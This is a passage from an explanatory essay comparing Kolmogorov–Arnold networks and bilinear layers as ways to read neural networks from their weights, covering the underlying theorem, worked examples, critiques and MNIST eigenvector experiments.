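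This doesn't work for points in the gaps, so the construction uses several copies with the gaps in different places. At any point, each of the n coordinates can fall into a gap of at most one copy. So at most n of the 2n + 1 copies fail, and the majority always work.

In effect, the inner functions compute an address and the outer functions store the answers. To turn an approximation into an exact equality, Kolmogorov repeatedly replaced the steps with smaller ones until the inner functions had fractal graphs. The theorem's exact representation is no use to a reader, because the inner functions are the same for every f and plotting them would reveal nothing about it.

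### Is the theorem relevant to neural networks?

In 1987 Robert Hecht-Nielsen suggested that the theorem could help people understand multilayer networks. Girosi and Poggio (1989) disagreed in *Representation Properties of Networks*, whose subtitle is "Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Irrelevant". According to Kurková's summary, they objected that the inner functions are extremely rough and that the outer functions depend on f in a way that no fixed formula with adjustable parameters can capture. Both objections matter because training adjusts a limited set of parameters a little at a time, so it can't produce a curve with detail at every scale. No proof could remove the roughness entirely, because the theorem is false if all the functions have to be smooth.

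Kurková replied that networks only need to approximate f. A function with a fractal graph is typically a limit of smooth functions, so one can replace it with a smooth function that is as close as one likes. This answers both objections, but it only gave her a proof that MLPs with two hidden layers can approximate any continuous function, and others had already shown that one hidden layer is enough. She argued that her proof was still valuable because it shows how to construct the approximation and how many neurons it might take, but it does not make the pieces more recognisable.

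The outer functions are also still hard to control. *Kolmogorov–Arnold stability* (2025) considers an adversary who distorts a network's inner workings. The representation survives a countable collection of distortions in fairly general circumstances, but continuous collections are an obstacle, mainly because there may be no common limit on how abruptly the outer functions vary.

Ziming Liu, a physics graduate student at MIT, returned to the theorem in January 2024. According to Quanta Magazine's *Novel Architecture Makes Neural Networks More Understandable*, his adviser Max Tegmark knew the 1989 paper and expected another dead end. Liu spent about a week building two-layer networks, as in the theorem, but none did well on the scientific tasks he had in mind. Tegmark then suggested adding more layers, and the results began to improve.

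Liu and colleagues accept the objection that the theorem's functions can be "non-smooth and even fractal" and may be impossible to learn. They reply that a network doesn't have to have two layers with exactly 2n + 1 sums, and that wider and deeper networks may be able to build the same function from smooth ones. They also expect most functions in science and daily life to be smooth and to have a sparse structure, in which each step combines only a few quantities. They compare this to the attitude of physicists, who often care more about typical cases than about the worst case.

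The conference version of the paper, by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), has a test of the part about depth. The function to be learned was

f = exp(½(sin(π(x₁² + x₂²)) + sin(π(x₃² + x₄²))))

A KAN's shape lists the number of nodes in each layer. The [4, 2, 1, 1] network has three layers of functions, which match the formula. The first can square the four inputs and add them in pairs, the second can take the sine of each sum, and the third can apply an exponential to the total. After training on 3,000 examples, the network's curves were smooth. A [4, 9, 1] network has two layers of functions and the 2n + 1 = 9 sums of the original theorem. It learned wildly oscillating curves on some connections, had higher error, and began to overfit on fine grids.

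That example covers only one function, chosen because its formula has three levels. But it shows that a network with an unsuitable shape can learn curves nobody could name, even when a readable network exists for the same function.

### How much of the theorem is left

Very little of the theorem's guarantee carries over to deep KANs. Liu and colleagues know of no version of it for more than two layers. They prove a different result, which assumes that f can be written as a KAN with smooth functions. Approximating each of these functions by cubic pieces on a grid of G intervals then gives an error of at most C/G⁴. Doubling G divides this bound by 16 however many inputs f has, but C depends on f and its representation, and so indirectly on the number of inputs.

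The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem guarantees a representation for every continuous function, but with rough pieces. Liu and colleagues' theorem requires smooth pieces and doesn't establish which functions have them. In the conference version, they acknowledge that this is a strong assumption and that the resulting rate shouldn't be expected in all applications of machine learning. A deep KAN keeps only the format of the original theorem, alternating functions of one variable with sums. Liu and colleagues describe KANs as "nothing more than combinations of splines and MLPs".

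### The curve on a connection

A computer can't store an arbitrary curve, so a KAN needs a family of curves with adjustable parameters. Liu and colleagues use

φ(x) = w₁b(x) + w₂ × spline(x)

The base function b(x) is swish, as in SwiGLU. The spline is a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces that meet at grid points. One way to build it is to add up fixed bumps, called B-splines:

spline(x) = Σᵢ cᵢBᵢ(x)

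Training adjusts the heights cᵢ as well as the weights w₁ and w₂.

Suppose the grid has five intervals between −1 and 1, with points at −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. A curve made of cubic pieces then needs eight bumps, each covering at most four neighbouring intervals. Changing the height of one bump changes the curve only where that bump lies. With 50 intervals, each bump covers less than a tenth of the range, so the curve can follow much finer detail.

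The base function helps with training. The spline starts close to zero, so each connection begins as a scaled copy of the swish function, and training then changes its shape. Each spline covers only a limited range, and a connection's inputs can drift outside it during training, so the program stretches the grid to cover them. If the inputs come to lie between −3 and 3, the connection's five-interval grid moves to −3, −1.8, −0.6, 0.6, 1.8 and 3.

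Liu and colleagues also refine the grid during training. They start with a few intervals, use least squares to fit a spline with more intervals to the curve learned so far, and continue training. An MLP has no equivalent, because making one larger usually means training a new network from scratch.

A finer grid can make a network less accurate on new examples. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a [2, 5, 1] network on 1,000 examples of exp(sin(πx₁) + x₂²). Each of its 15 functions has roughly one parameter per grid interval, so the network has as many parameters as examples at about 67 intervals. The error on new examples was lowest at about 50 intervals and then rose, a sign that the curves had begun to fit quirks of the training examples. A [2, 1, 1] network, which is easier to read because it has only three functions, achieved a lower error on new examples.

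Other researchers have kept a curve on each connection but changed how they represent it. *A Survey on Kolmogorov-Arnold Network* (Somvanshi, Javed and colleagues, 2024) describes versions that use wavelets, Gaussian bumps or Chebyshev polynomials, often for speed.

### From a trained network to a formula

The usual problem is that no one knows in advance which shape of network will suit the data. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with a network that is too large and then simplifying it. They illustrate the procedure with an imaginary user called Alice, who has data generated by

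f(x₁, x₂) = exp(sin(πx₁) + x₂²)

but doesn't know the formula.

Alice starts with a [2, 5, 1] network and trains it with a two-part penalty on complexity. The first part is the total size of the functions in each layer, where a function's size is the average absolute value of its output over the data. The second is an entropy, which is high when many functions share that total equally. Four functions of size ¼ have the same total as one function of size 1, but their entropy is ln 4 (about 1.39) while the single function's is 0, so the penalty pushes the network towards using few connections. Liu and colleagues found that penalising the total size alone was not enough.

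Alice then plots the network, with a small graph on every connection. Connections with small outputs appear faded. Four of the five hidden nodes look useless, and an automatic step removes them. It keeps a node only if its largest incoming function and its largest outgoing function both have a size above 0.01. This leaves a [2, 1, 1] network with three curves.

She then has to recognise them. Liu and colleagues' software, pykan, can suggest candidates if she has no idea. Suppose that she correctly picks a sine, a square and an exponential. The curves won't match the textbook versions exactly, so for each one the program looks for constants that make

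c × f(ax + b) + d

fit as closely as possible. It searches a grid of values for a and b, and finds c and d by linear regression.

These constants are necessary because the data don't fully determine what the hidden node holds. The node could also hold sin(πx₁) + x₂² + 3 if the last curve were exp(s − 3) instead of exp(s). The two networks compute the same function but have different plots.

Finally, Alice trains the network again, adjusting only the constants. The error falls to the limit of the computer's precision, which tells her that she has the right formula, and the program prints it as

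1.0 × e^(1.0x₂² + 1.0 sin(3.14x₁))

For the input (0.5, 1), the finished network works like this:

| Connection | Function | Number in | Number out |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ to hidden node | sin(πx₁) | 0.5 | 1 |
| x₂ to hidden node | x₂² | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden node to output | exp(s) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 7.39 |

Each function in the table stays the same whatever the value of the other input, whereas in the first section's toy ReLU network, the effect of x₁ at a given neuron depended on x₂. Here, the effect of x₁ on the final output still depends on x₂, because the exponential acts on the sum of their terms, but the formula shows exactly how.

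The example is about as favourable as possible. Liu and colleagues knew the answer, chose a formula that a tiny KAN can represent exactly, and assumed that Alice would guess the names correctly. The example doesn't show whether the method finds correct formulas on harder problems.

*KAN: Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* argues that ordinary symbolic regression, which searches directly for a short formula that fits the data, is brittle because it either succeeds or fails and produces nothing helpful along the way. A KAN at least produces curves. One test used the formula exp(J₀(20x₁) + x₂²), where J₀ is an oscillating function called a Bessel function. Symbolic regression can't find this formula unless J₀ is on its list of functions. The KAN still learned the J₀ curve, and a user could look at it and use it without knowing its name.

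### How a KAN multiplies

A bilinear neuron multiplies two inputs in one step. A KAN's nodes can only add, so the network has to obtain products indirectly. When Liu and colleagues trained a [2, 5, 1] network on x₁x₂, pruning left two hidden nodes, with straight lines and parabolas on the connections. The network was using the identity

2x₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁² + x₂²)

With the factor of 2 moved to the last layer, the calculation for the input (3, 2) is:

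| What the hidden node adds up | Value | Function to the output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 5 | ½s² | 12.5 |
| x₁² + x₂² | 13 | −½s | −6.5 |

The contributions add up to 6, as they should. But a reader who saw only the four curves in the first layer and the two in the second would need some algebra to realise that the network multiplies its inputs. The second hidden node holds x₁² + x₂², the squared distance from the origin, which is unrelated to what people mean by a product.

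The network could also have used x₁x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4. *KAN 2.0* (2024), a follow-up by Liu and his collaborators, gives this as the identity used by the KAN in its own example, and describes it as "far from obvious" from the plot. The eigenvectors of a bilinear neuron produce the same pair of squares. Both designs can thus turn a simple product into a difference of squares, but with a bilinear layer the reader can also see the product in the original weights.

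Sometimes an unexpected rewriting is informative. In special relativity, two velocities u and v in the same direction, measured as fractions of the speed of light, combine to (u + v)/(1 + uv). Liu and colleagues built a KAN for this by hand, with separate stages for the product, the division and the final multiplication, and needed five layers. Training and pruning produced one with two. In hindsight they could explain it by the identity

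(u + v)/(1 + uv) = tanh(artanh u + artanh v)

Liu and colleagues print arctan where artanh is needed. Physicists call artanh u the rapidity, and rapidities add. For u = v = 0.5, both sides of the equation are 0.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that someone who had never heard of rapidity might have discovered it from the network. They also found that trained KANs were usually smaller than the ones they had designed. They note that this can make a network harder to interpret, because it does a calculation in fewer steps than people are used to.

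### KAN 2.0: multiplication, scores and known structure

*KAN 2.0* deals with the multiplication problem by adding nodes that multiply. Some nodes in a layer still add up their incoming curves, while others multiply two such sums. When trained on x₁x₂, the network used one multiplication node, and all its curves were straight lines. A multiplication node whose incoming curves are all straight lines is a bilinear neuron with biases, since it multiplies one weighted sum by another.

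The new version also measures importance differently. The first paper ranked connections by the size of their outputs. But a connection can have a large output that later layers ignore. The new attribution score works backwards from the output, which starts with a score of 1. Each connection receives the score of the node it leads to, multiplied by the ratio of the variation in the connection's output to the variation in the node's value (both as standard deviations). A node's score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing connections. If everything after a node is flat, the node scores 0 no matter how large its values are. In a test on

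y = (x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)²

all four inputs matter equally. The old measure ranked x₃ and x₄ above x₁ and x₂, while the new one scored all four about the same. Users can also drop inputs with low scores before trying to read the network.

Scientists can build what they already know into a KAN in several ways, such as supplying extra inputs. The mass of a moving object in special relativity is m₀/√(1 − v²/c²), and a KAN that receives only m₀, v and c needs five connections to compute it. If the user also supplies γ, the physicists' symbol for 1/√(1 − v²/c²), the mass is m₀ × γ, and two connections are enough.

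In this example, one training run produced a network that used both γ and β = v/c. To test whether it needed both, a user can save the network, remove one variable and retrain, then return to the saved version and remove the other instead. The error was 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ with only β and 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ with only γ, so γ was the better choice. β was a plausible substitute because γ is close to 1 + β²/2 at low speeds. A clean plot can therefore still contain the wrong variable, and the user has to think of checking for it.

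A compiler called kanpiler turns a known formula into a KAN. It converted all 120 formulas in a standard collection from Richard Feynman's physics textbooks. A user can then widen the network and train it on data to learn whatever the formula leaves out. For example, *KAN 2.0* started from the usual expression for a pendulum's kinetic energy, half the square of the speed, and the network learned the potential energy as 1 − cos(q), where q is the angle.

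The same method only partly worked for a particle moving at close to the speed of light. The naming step identified the potential energy but not the kinetic energy, which is (1 − v²)^(−1/2) − 1 in suitable units, because the program only tries simple functions and this is one function inside another. The researchers had to assume that the inner function was a square, and then trained another small KAN to learn the outer one.

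Other tools extract structure from a network without naming its curves. For example, a function of x₁ and x₂ is the sum of a part that depends only on x₁ and a part that depends only on x₂ if its mixed second derivative, ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂, is zero everywhere. By applying such tests repeatedly, the program can draw a tree that shows which variables combine first. For a bilinear output xᵀQx, the second derivatives are twice the entries of the interaction matrix, so a reader could look them up. For a KAN, the program has to compute them from the trained network. It can do the same for an MLP, so this part of the toolkit isn't an argument for KANs in particular. In the two simple examples in *KAN 2.0*, KANs and MLPs both gave the correct tree after enough training.

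The creators of Kolmogorov–Arnold networks also broadened what they meant by interpretability. They thought their first paper defined it too narrowly, almost entirely as finding a formula, which may be impossible for many systems in chemistry and biology. They now distinguish three kinds of explanation: which variables matter, how those variables group together, and the formula itself.

### What the proponents claim

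Liu and colleagues claimed in 2024 that KANs were more accurate and more interpretable than MLPs "on small-scale AI + Science tasks". In the conference version, they put interpretability first and recommend KANs especially when a user wants it. They keep their accuracy claims but acknowledge that KANs can be slower to train. Neither version presents evidence that anyone could read a large language model this way. According to the review *Scientific Machine Learning with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025), researchers have since applied KANs to many kinds of problems in science and engineering, including searching for physical laws and solving differential equations.

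Liu and colleagues call KANs "collaborators" for the user, who decides which curves to name, which to fix in advance and which simplifications to try. In one of their physics examples, Alice wants to find the boundary between two phases of a material, which depends on a quantity λ and the energy E. She assumes the boundary has the form λ = h(E), makes the curve for λ a straight line, and chooses the output function herself because the task is to sort points into two classes. The network then has only h to learn, and the result closely matches the theory. Much of the readability comes from what Alice already knew. In their other main example, on the mathematics of knots, Liu and colleagues recovered several known relations and said they had not yet discovered anything new.

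Problems like these also have named inputs and outputs, such as mass, energy or velocity, so a short formula connecting them can mean something to a scientist even if the nodes in between have no names. A KAN deep inside a language model would not have this advantage.

Tegmark described the goal to Quanta Magazine as "a formula you can write down on a T-shirt". Brice Ménard, a physicist at Johns Hopkins who studies machine learning, agreed that KANs are good at finding a simple equation when there is one. He expected them to work best in fields such as physics, where equations tend to have very few variables. Liu and Tegmark accepted this but didn't consider it a drawback. Tegmark said that almost all famous scientific formulas can be written in terms of functions of one or two variables.

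## The case that readable weights are not enough

Much of the case against reading networks from their weights starts from the fact that the quantities inside a network have no names. Sharkey and Pearce et al., who favor this approach, acknowledge several of the difficulties.

### Exact equations in unknown variables

Olah argues that nobody can understand a weight without knowing what the activations on either side of it represent. He says a program written as one giant function might be hard to follow, but one whose memory nobody has divided into meaningful variables would be "terrifying".

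An exact equation in the wrong variables can also mislead. Suppose that the earlier layers of an image model detect cars with strength c and cats with strength a, but pass both signals on in mixed form, as x₁ = c + a and x₂ = c − a. A bilinear neuron then computes x₁x₂. A reader who takes x₁ and x₂ to be meaningful will conclude that the neuron detects two things occurring together. Substituting the definitions gives

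x₁x₂ = (c + a)(c − a) = c² − a²

so the neuron actually compares the car signal with the cat signal, and the two don't interact at all.

| Image | c | a | x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat only | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With two features and two coordinates, a reader who suspected the mixing could undo it by choosing better coordinates. Superposition removes that option, because no set of coordinates has room for every feature. Take the pentagon from the toy models of superposition, with five features in two dimensions. Suppose a layer has five neurons, each of which squares the input's component along one feature's direction, and that the output is the sum. Working out the interaction matrix gives

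2.5(x₁² + x₂²)

Both eigenvalues are 2.5, so every direction in the plane is an eigenvector, and the directions of the five features can't be recovered from the matrix. In this example a reader could still find those directions in W and V, but a layer with only two neurons could compute the same output. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee eigenvectors will be monosemantic, and they expect the requirement that eigenvectors be perpendicular to cause problems when many eigenvectors matter.

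Sharkey's answer, as the section on bilinear layers explained, is to study how a layer builds its features instead of listing them. Olah's essay offers another partial answer, noting that the meaning of a program's variables ultimately comes from how the program uses them. If that is also true of networks, an exact list of what a direction interacts with is evidence about what the direction represents. Pearce and colleagues propose, but do not test, applying the methods behind sparse autoencoders to the bilinear tensor, which might find features in the weights without forcing them to be perpendicular.

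In the car and cat example, a reader could not find the mixing in the neuron's own weights, but could find it by tracing x₁ and x₂ back to the pixels. This seems to me the defenders' best hope, but it works only if every layer in between is readable too, and the number of terms grows with each layer.

### One function, several exact readings

Knowing the variables doesn't settle how to describe what a network does with them. The product x₁x₂ has already appeared in four forms:

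| Reading | Formula | Intermediate quantities at (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron that multiplies | x₁ × x₂ | 3 and 2 |
| The eigenvectors of that neuron | ((x₁ + x₂)/2)² − ((x₁ − x₂)/2)² | 2.5 and 0.5 |
| A KAN with squares | ½(x₁ + x₂)² − ½(x₁² + x₂²) | 5 and 13 |
| A KAN with logarithms | exp(log x₁ + log x₂) | 1.10 and 0.69 |

All four give 6, although the last works only for positive inputs. There are infinitely many others. For any number t except zero,

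x₁x₂ = ((tx₁ + x₂/t)/2)² − ((tx₁ − x₂/t)/2)²

The eigenvectors correspond to t = 1, the only version whose two directions are perpendicular (apart from changes of sign). Requiring perpendicular directions makes the answer unique, but the answer still depends on the scale of the inputs. If an earlier layer doubles x₁ and this layer halves its weight on x₁ to compensate, the network computes the same function, but the eigenvectors now combine 2x₁ with x₂ instead of x₁ with x₂.

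Defenders of bilinear layers can reply that the interaction matrix is not arbitrary. Once the inputs and their scale are fixed, two bilinear layers produce the same output for every input only if their symmetric matrices are identical. The formula above gives the same matrix for every value of t, with ½ in the two off-diagonal cells. People who break the matrix down differently can still check their descriptions against it. The curves of a KAN provide no such common reference, because the network with squares and the network with logarithms have different curves and different hidden nodes.

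Comparing inputs with outputs can't show which of these readings describes the network's own calculation, because the formulas always agree. A researcher can, however, change a number in the middle of the calculation. At the input (3, 2), adding 1 to Wx in the bilinear neuron raises the output from 6 to 8. Adding 1 to the first hidden node of the KAN with squares raises it from 6 to 11.5. The description "multiplying its inputs" is right about that KAN's function, but it isn't enough to predict this result.

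Such a test favours the quantities that a network actually holds, which in a bilinear layer are the outputs of its neurons. Those may be polysemantic, so a description that uses them may be the most faithful to the network's computation but the least meaningful. Another criterion is reuse. If x₁ also feeds ten other neurons, a description that includes x₁ as a part explains more of the network. Sharkey prefers directions that are statistically independent on real inputs, which is a third possible criterion, but using it requires going back to the activations.

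### The number of interactions

A bilinear layer with 512 inputs has 131,328 pair weights for each output. Reading them at one per second would take about 36 hours without a break, and reading the weights for all 512 outputs would take more than two years.

Writing out all the eigenvectors makes the list about twice as long, because there are 512 vectors with 512 entries each, or 262,144 numbers. The list gets shorter only if most of the eigenvectors are discarded. Two eigenvectors and their eigenvalues, for example, take up 1,026 numbers. A practical reading therefore depends on the matrix being low-rank or having most of its entries close to zero. Neither property follows from the algebra.

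Low rank and many zeros are different kinds of simplicity. The function (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₅₁₂)² has only one eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue, but its table has no zeros. The table for x₁² + x₂² + … + x₅₁₂² is zero everywhere off the diagonal, but its 512 eigenvalues are all equal. Both functions can be written on one line, yet a reader who looked only for low rank or only for zeros would miss one of them. A table of random numbers has neither property and probably has no short description.

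Sharkey anticipated the problem and proposed starting with the largest weights, especially for features that often occur together. That is sensible, but many small weights can add up to a large output. If every entry in the table is 0.001 and every input is 1, the output is about 262, even though no single weight looks important. Eigenvectors handle this case well because a single eigenvector captures the whole table.

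The main reply comes from experiments by Pearce and colleagues, who found that only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues mattered in an image classifier. In their language models, two eigenvectors were enough to approximate most of the output features they studied with a correlation above 0.75, measured on inputs where the feature was active. This is encouraging, but a correlation of 0.75 accounts for only a little over half of the variation. Olah argues more generally that size need not prevent understanding, since compiled operating systems are also enormous and people often manage to understand them eventually. But engineers built those systems from parts they understood, and training does not have to produce parts that anyone understands.

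KANs have a similar problem. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 curves to look at. Liu and colleagues argue that KANs can usually be much smaller than MLPs. In one test on a differential equation, a two-layer KAN of width 10 had an error of 10⁻⁷ with about 100 parameters, while a four-layer MLP of width 100 had an error of 10⁻⁵ with 10,000. The smaller size helps with small scientific problems, but we can't infer from it how many curves a language model would need.

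### Is a KAN an ordinary network in another notation?

Schoots, Villani and uit de Bos (2025) show in *Relating Piecewise Linear Kolmogorov Arnold Networks to ReLU Networks* how to convert KANs whose curves consist of straight segments into ReLU networks, and how to convert ReLU networks into such KANs. The converted network gives exactly the same output as the original for every input.

Going from a ReLU network to a KAN is easy. The toy network from the first section computes

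y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Written as a KAN, the network has the same two hidden nodes. The four curves in its first layer are the straight lines x₁, x₂, x₁ and −x₂, and the two curves in its second layer are the hinges ReLU(s) and −ReLU(s). In general, the conversion keeps the number and width of the layers and adds four parameters per neuron to describe the hinges.

Schoots and colleagues suggest that users could train a ReLU network, convert it and gain the interpretability of a KAN. The toy network gives reason to doubt this. Its six curves are all simple, but the effect of x₁ still depends on which neurons are on. Any converted network consists of lines and hinges, whatever it has learned, so the plots add no information beyond the weights. The paper is purely theoretical and doesn't test whether people find the converted networks easier to read.

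In the other direction, each curve becomes a small group of neurons. Take a curve that passes through zero with slope 1, steepens to slope 3 at x = 1, and is flat after x = 2. It equals

1 − ReLU(1 − x) + 3ReLU(x − 1) − 3ReLU(x − 2)

At x = 3 this gives 1 − 0 + 6 − 3 = 4, as it should. The curve has three segments and needs three neurons. (The matrices printed in the paper's proof put the changes of slope inside the ReLUs, which gives wrong values for most curves. The formula here avoids the slip and needs no more neurons.)

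A KAN with L layers of width n, whose curves have k + 1 segments, becomes a much wider ReLU network, with L + 1 layers of width n²(k + 1). For a KAN of width 10 with five segments per curve, each layer of the ReLU network has 500 neurons. Schoots and colleagues count no additional non-zero parameters, but this seems to hold only if the KAN's nodes remain as a separate linear step. Between two such layers, there are then 500 weights leading into the ten nodes and 500 leading out. The proof merges these two sets of weights to save layers, which produces 25,000 non-zero weights.

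The original KANs have smooth curves, which a ReLU network can't reproduce exactly because its output is made of straight pieces. *Leveraging KANs for Expedient Training of Multichannel MLPs* (Actor, Southworth and colleagues, 2025) extends the correspondence by using powers of ReLU, such as its cube for cubic splines. An invertible linear map turns the heights of a spline's bumps into weights on these functions, so the two descriptions contain the same information. *Multilevel Training for Kolmogorov Arnold Networks* (2026) starts from the same transformation. Actor and colleagues leave out the swish function that Liu and colleagues add to each curve, and powers of ReLU can't match swish exactly.

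Vikas Dhiman made a similar case less formally in a critical review of the original KAN paper, which he summarised on the forum LessWrong. He called it a good paper but "more hype than substance". He argued that KANs are MLPs with splines as activation functions, and that MLPs can also be said to learn their activation functions, depending on what counts as one. The conversions largely support this view. He also objected that the paper hardly uses the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, and would have preferred a name that mentioned splines. Liu and colleagues' account of how little of the theorem carries over to deep KANs supports much of this objection.

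His last criticism concerns the curse of dimensionality, the exponential growth in the resources needed to learn a function as it gains inputs. A grid with ten intervals for each of ten inputs already has ten billion cells. Liu and colleagues claim that KANs can avoid this growth when the data have a compositional structure, with simple functions combined in stages. Dhiman answered that if KANs could do this, so could MLPs. For curves made of straight segments, the conversion supports him because a ReLU network can represent whatever the KAN represents, using resources that don't grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Both networks avoid the exponential growth because of the function's structure. Hou, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, likewise find no rigorous foundation for the claim, and they attribute most of the reported advantages of KANs to spline activations.

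However, two networks that can represent the same functions may still differ in what they learn and how easily people can read them. Actor and colleagues show that a training step on the heights of the bumps changes the equivalent ReLU weights differently from a step on those weights directly, because it mixes the updates for neighbouring grid points. In a simple fitting problem, some combinations of ReLU weights become ever slower to learn as the grid gets finer, while the spline version avoids this slowdown.

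The spline description is also local, because each bump covers only part of the curve. Changing a ReLU weight can have effects much further away. In the formula for the three-segment curve, changing the weight on ReLU(x − 1) from 3 to 3.1 moves the curve by 0.9 at x = 10. Actor and colleagues say this far reach makes ReLU weights harder to interpret. Splines also keep the inputs separate within a layer. With two inputs and five intervals each, the first layer's grid has eight lines, all parallel to an axis, whereas the toy ReLU network has diagonal boundaries that depend on both inputs.

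So the equivalence undermines any claim that KANs can compute things MLPs can't, but it has little bearing on readability. Source code and its compiled version also compute the same thing, yet the source is much easier to read. Hou and colleagues, though otherwise very critical of them, found that KANs outperform MLPs in symbolic regression, and much of the case for KANs' readability depends on that task.

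### What evidence would count

Olah's argument would be much weaker if researchers could label directions in the middle of a bilinear network from the weights alone, without seeing any activations, and then use those labels to predict the network's behaviour on new inputs. If they could do this only after a sparse autoencoder had supplied the features, that would support Olah, although the weights might still explain how those features interact.

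The most useful experiments for choosing between exact readings would change the quantities that a reading treats as parts. A good reading should predict the result, and its parts should have a recognisable function elsewhere in the network. It would also help to retrain the network from different random weights and check whether the same parts appear. If equally accurate networks keep producing different parts, a reader has learned about one network but not about how the task has to be done.

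The argument from size depends on how the number of important eigenvectors changes as models grow. If a handful per output is still enough in much larger models, the figure of 131,328 weights hardly matters. Correlations are only weak evidence that a handful is enough. A stricter test would delete the remaining eigenvectors throughout a model and measure how much its predictions worsen. If the number that must be kept grows in proportion to the layer's width, the sceptics are right that an exact decomposition only replaces the problem of reading many weights with that of reading many eigenvectors.

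To find out whether KANs are more than a change of notation, researchers could train a KAN and an equivalent ReLU network on data from a hidden formula, with the same penalties and pruning, and group the ReLU neurons into curves that people can plot. If people recovered the formula equally often from both, the advantage would come from the plotting and pruning, which MLPs could also use. The comparison would have to specify which family of curves the KAN uses. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (2025) reports that attempts to compare KANs and MLPs fairly on differential equations have often contradicted one another, largely because the results depend on that choice.

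## Do the parts found in bilinear weights match what the network computes?

A reading of bilinear weights is easiest to test on an image classifier with a single bilinear layer. The inputs are pixels and the outputs are labels, so nobody has to look for features first. Pearce and colleagues trained such classifiers on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains ten classes of clothing. Each is a standard collection of 70,000 small greyscale images.

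The model has a linear embedding that turns the 784 pixel values into a shorter list of numbers (512 in the main example), a bilinear layer that combines these numbers in pairs, and a linear output head that converts the result into ten scores, one per class. Each score has its own interaction matrix and therefore its own eigenvectors. Because the embedding is linear, Pearce and colleagues could map every eigenvector back to pixels and show it as an image, with blue for positive weights and red for negative ones.

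### What the pictures look like

For each digit, the eigenvector with the largest positive eigenvalue resembles either the whole digit or a typical stroke. The digit 5 has two leading eigenvectors that respond to its horizontal top stroke at slightly different heights, and two more that respond to its lower part. Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues lower the digit's score and tend to show what would make the image a different digit. For example, the strongest one for 4 shows a stroke that would turn the 4 into a 9.

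The eigenvectors for clothing look more like edges than whole garments. For trousers, the leading eigenvector picks out the gap between the legs. This relies on the XOR-like behaviour of eigenvectors. If an image has fabric in both the blue and the red regions, as with a dress, their contributions should cancel.

Pearce and colleagues call this a qualitative assessment, meaning that they looked at the pictures and found them recognisable. Unlike the softmax and sparse autoencoder experiments, theirs did not use blind scoring. In an online summary, they write that the method can produce "very interpretable structure from the weights alone". But it matters more whether a picture predicts what the network does with an image than whether it looks like a digit.

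The parts do not always match what the network computes. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues list the images that activate each eigenvector most strongly, and the top three for the leading eigenvector of the digit 1 are all 4s. The strongest negative eigenvector for 1 responds to a horizontal line in the middle of the image, which a 4 has and a 1 lacks, so they expect the two contributions to cancel. If they are right, the network handles 4s correctly, but someone who looked only at the leading eigenvector would misjudge its effect. The second positive eigenvector for 1 has blue and red regions, with opposite signs, that show 1s with different slants. Squaring removes the sign, so the eigenvector responds to both slants, and Pearce and colleagues describe it as polysemantic.

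The positive eigenvectors for 5, 6 and 8 all responded about equally to one badly drawn 5. The network still classified it correctly because the negative eigenvectors lowered the score for 5 much less than the scores for 6 and 8. The eigenvectors' contributions explain this decision exactly, but only when the reader adds up all of them.

### Repeated training and discarded eigenvectors

Pearce and colleagues also tested whether networks trained from different random weights learn the same parts. They compared the leading eigenvectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity over all digits was between 0.8 and 0.9 (angles of about 37 to 26 degrees), and it tended to be higher for larger networks. Two random directions in a space of 784 pixels would typically have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so chance can't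 explain the agreement.

The agreement is weaker between networks of very different sizes. When Pearce and colleagues looked for the best match to each leading eigenvector of a network of width 300, they found matches of around 0.9 in networks of the same width, but only 0.5 to 0.6 in one of width 30. They note that even these weaker matches can look similar. Some of the agreement presumably comes from the training images, which the networks share, since any method that learns roughly what an average 3 looks like will learn roughly the same thing each time. Comparing the eigenvectors with simple averages of the training images would help show how much.

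The other quantitative test was to delete eigenvectors. Pearce and colleagues report that keeping only a handful per digit reduced accuracy by 0.01%, or one image in the 10,000-image MNIST test set. The workshop paper reports a drop of less than 1% with ten eigenvectors per digit. That leaves a hundred eigenvectors to look at, which a person could do in an afternoon, instead of the 5,120 from a full decomposition of a network of width 512.

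This is stronger evidence than the correlations for language models in the previous section, because it measures how the network's answers change when the other eigenvectors are deleted. But accuracy depends only on which of the ten scores is highest. A score can change a lot without changing that, so the deletion may still have affected the network's confidence.

### A classifier with a known answer

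An interpretation of a network is easier to check when someone knows the rule the network learned. In 2023, Stephen Casper set interpretability researchers such a challenge. He labelled MNIST images by a secret rule, trained a small convolutional network on the labels, and asked others to work out the rule from the network. The network had 95.58% accuracy on the test images. One of Casper's hints was a picture of a 1.

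To solve it, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (*Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges EIS VII*, 2023) recorded the activations of a layer of 200 neurons and plotted them in two dimensions, where the images formed a V. They then generated the input that each neuron responded to most strongly. Some of these inputs looked like a 1, and others like a 1 with light and dark reversed. After some trial and error, they found that the network compares each image with a hidden target, the 1 from the hint. It assigns one label to images that are very similar to either the target or its negative, and the other label to everything in between.

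They also tested the explanation by intervening on the network. They identified 48 neurons that respond to the target, 31 that respond to its negative, and 121 that do nothing. Disabling the 31 neurons reduced the network's accuracy to chance on images that resemble the negative and had almost no effect on images that resemble the target. Disabling the 48 neurons did the reverse. When they replaced the activations of all the neurons with activations from other images that should be equivalent under their explanation, 93 to 94% of the network's answers stayed the same. Casper confirmed the solution.

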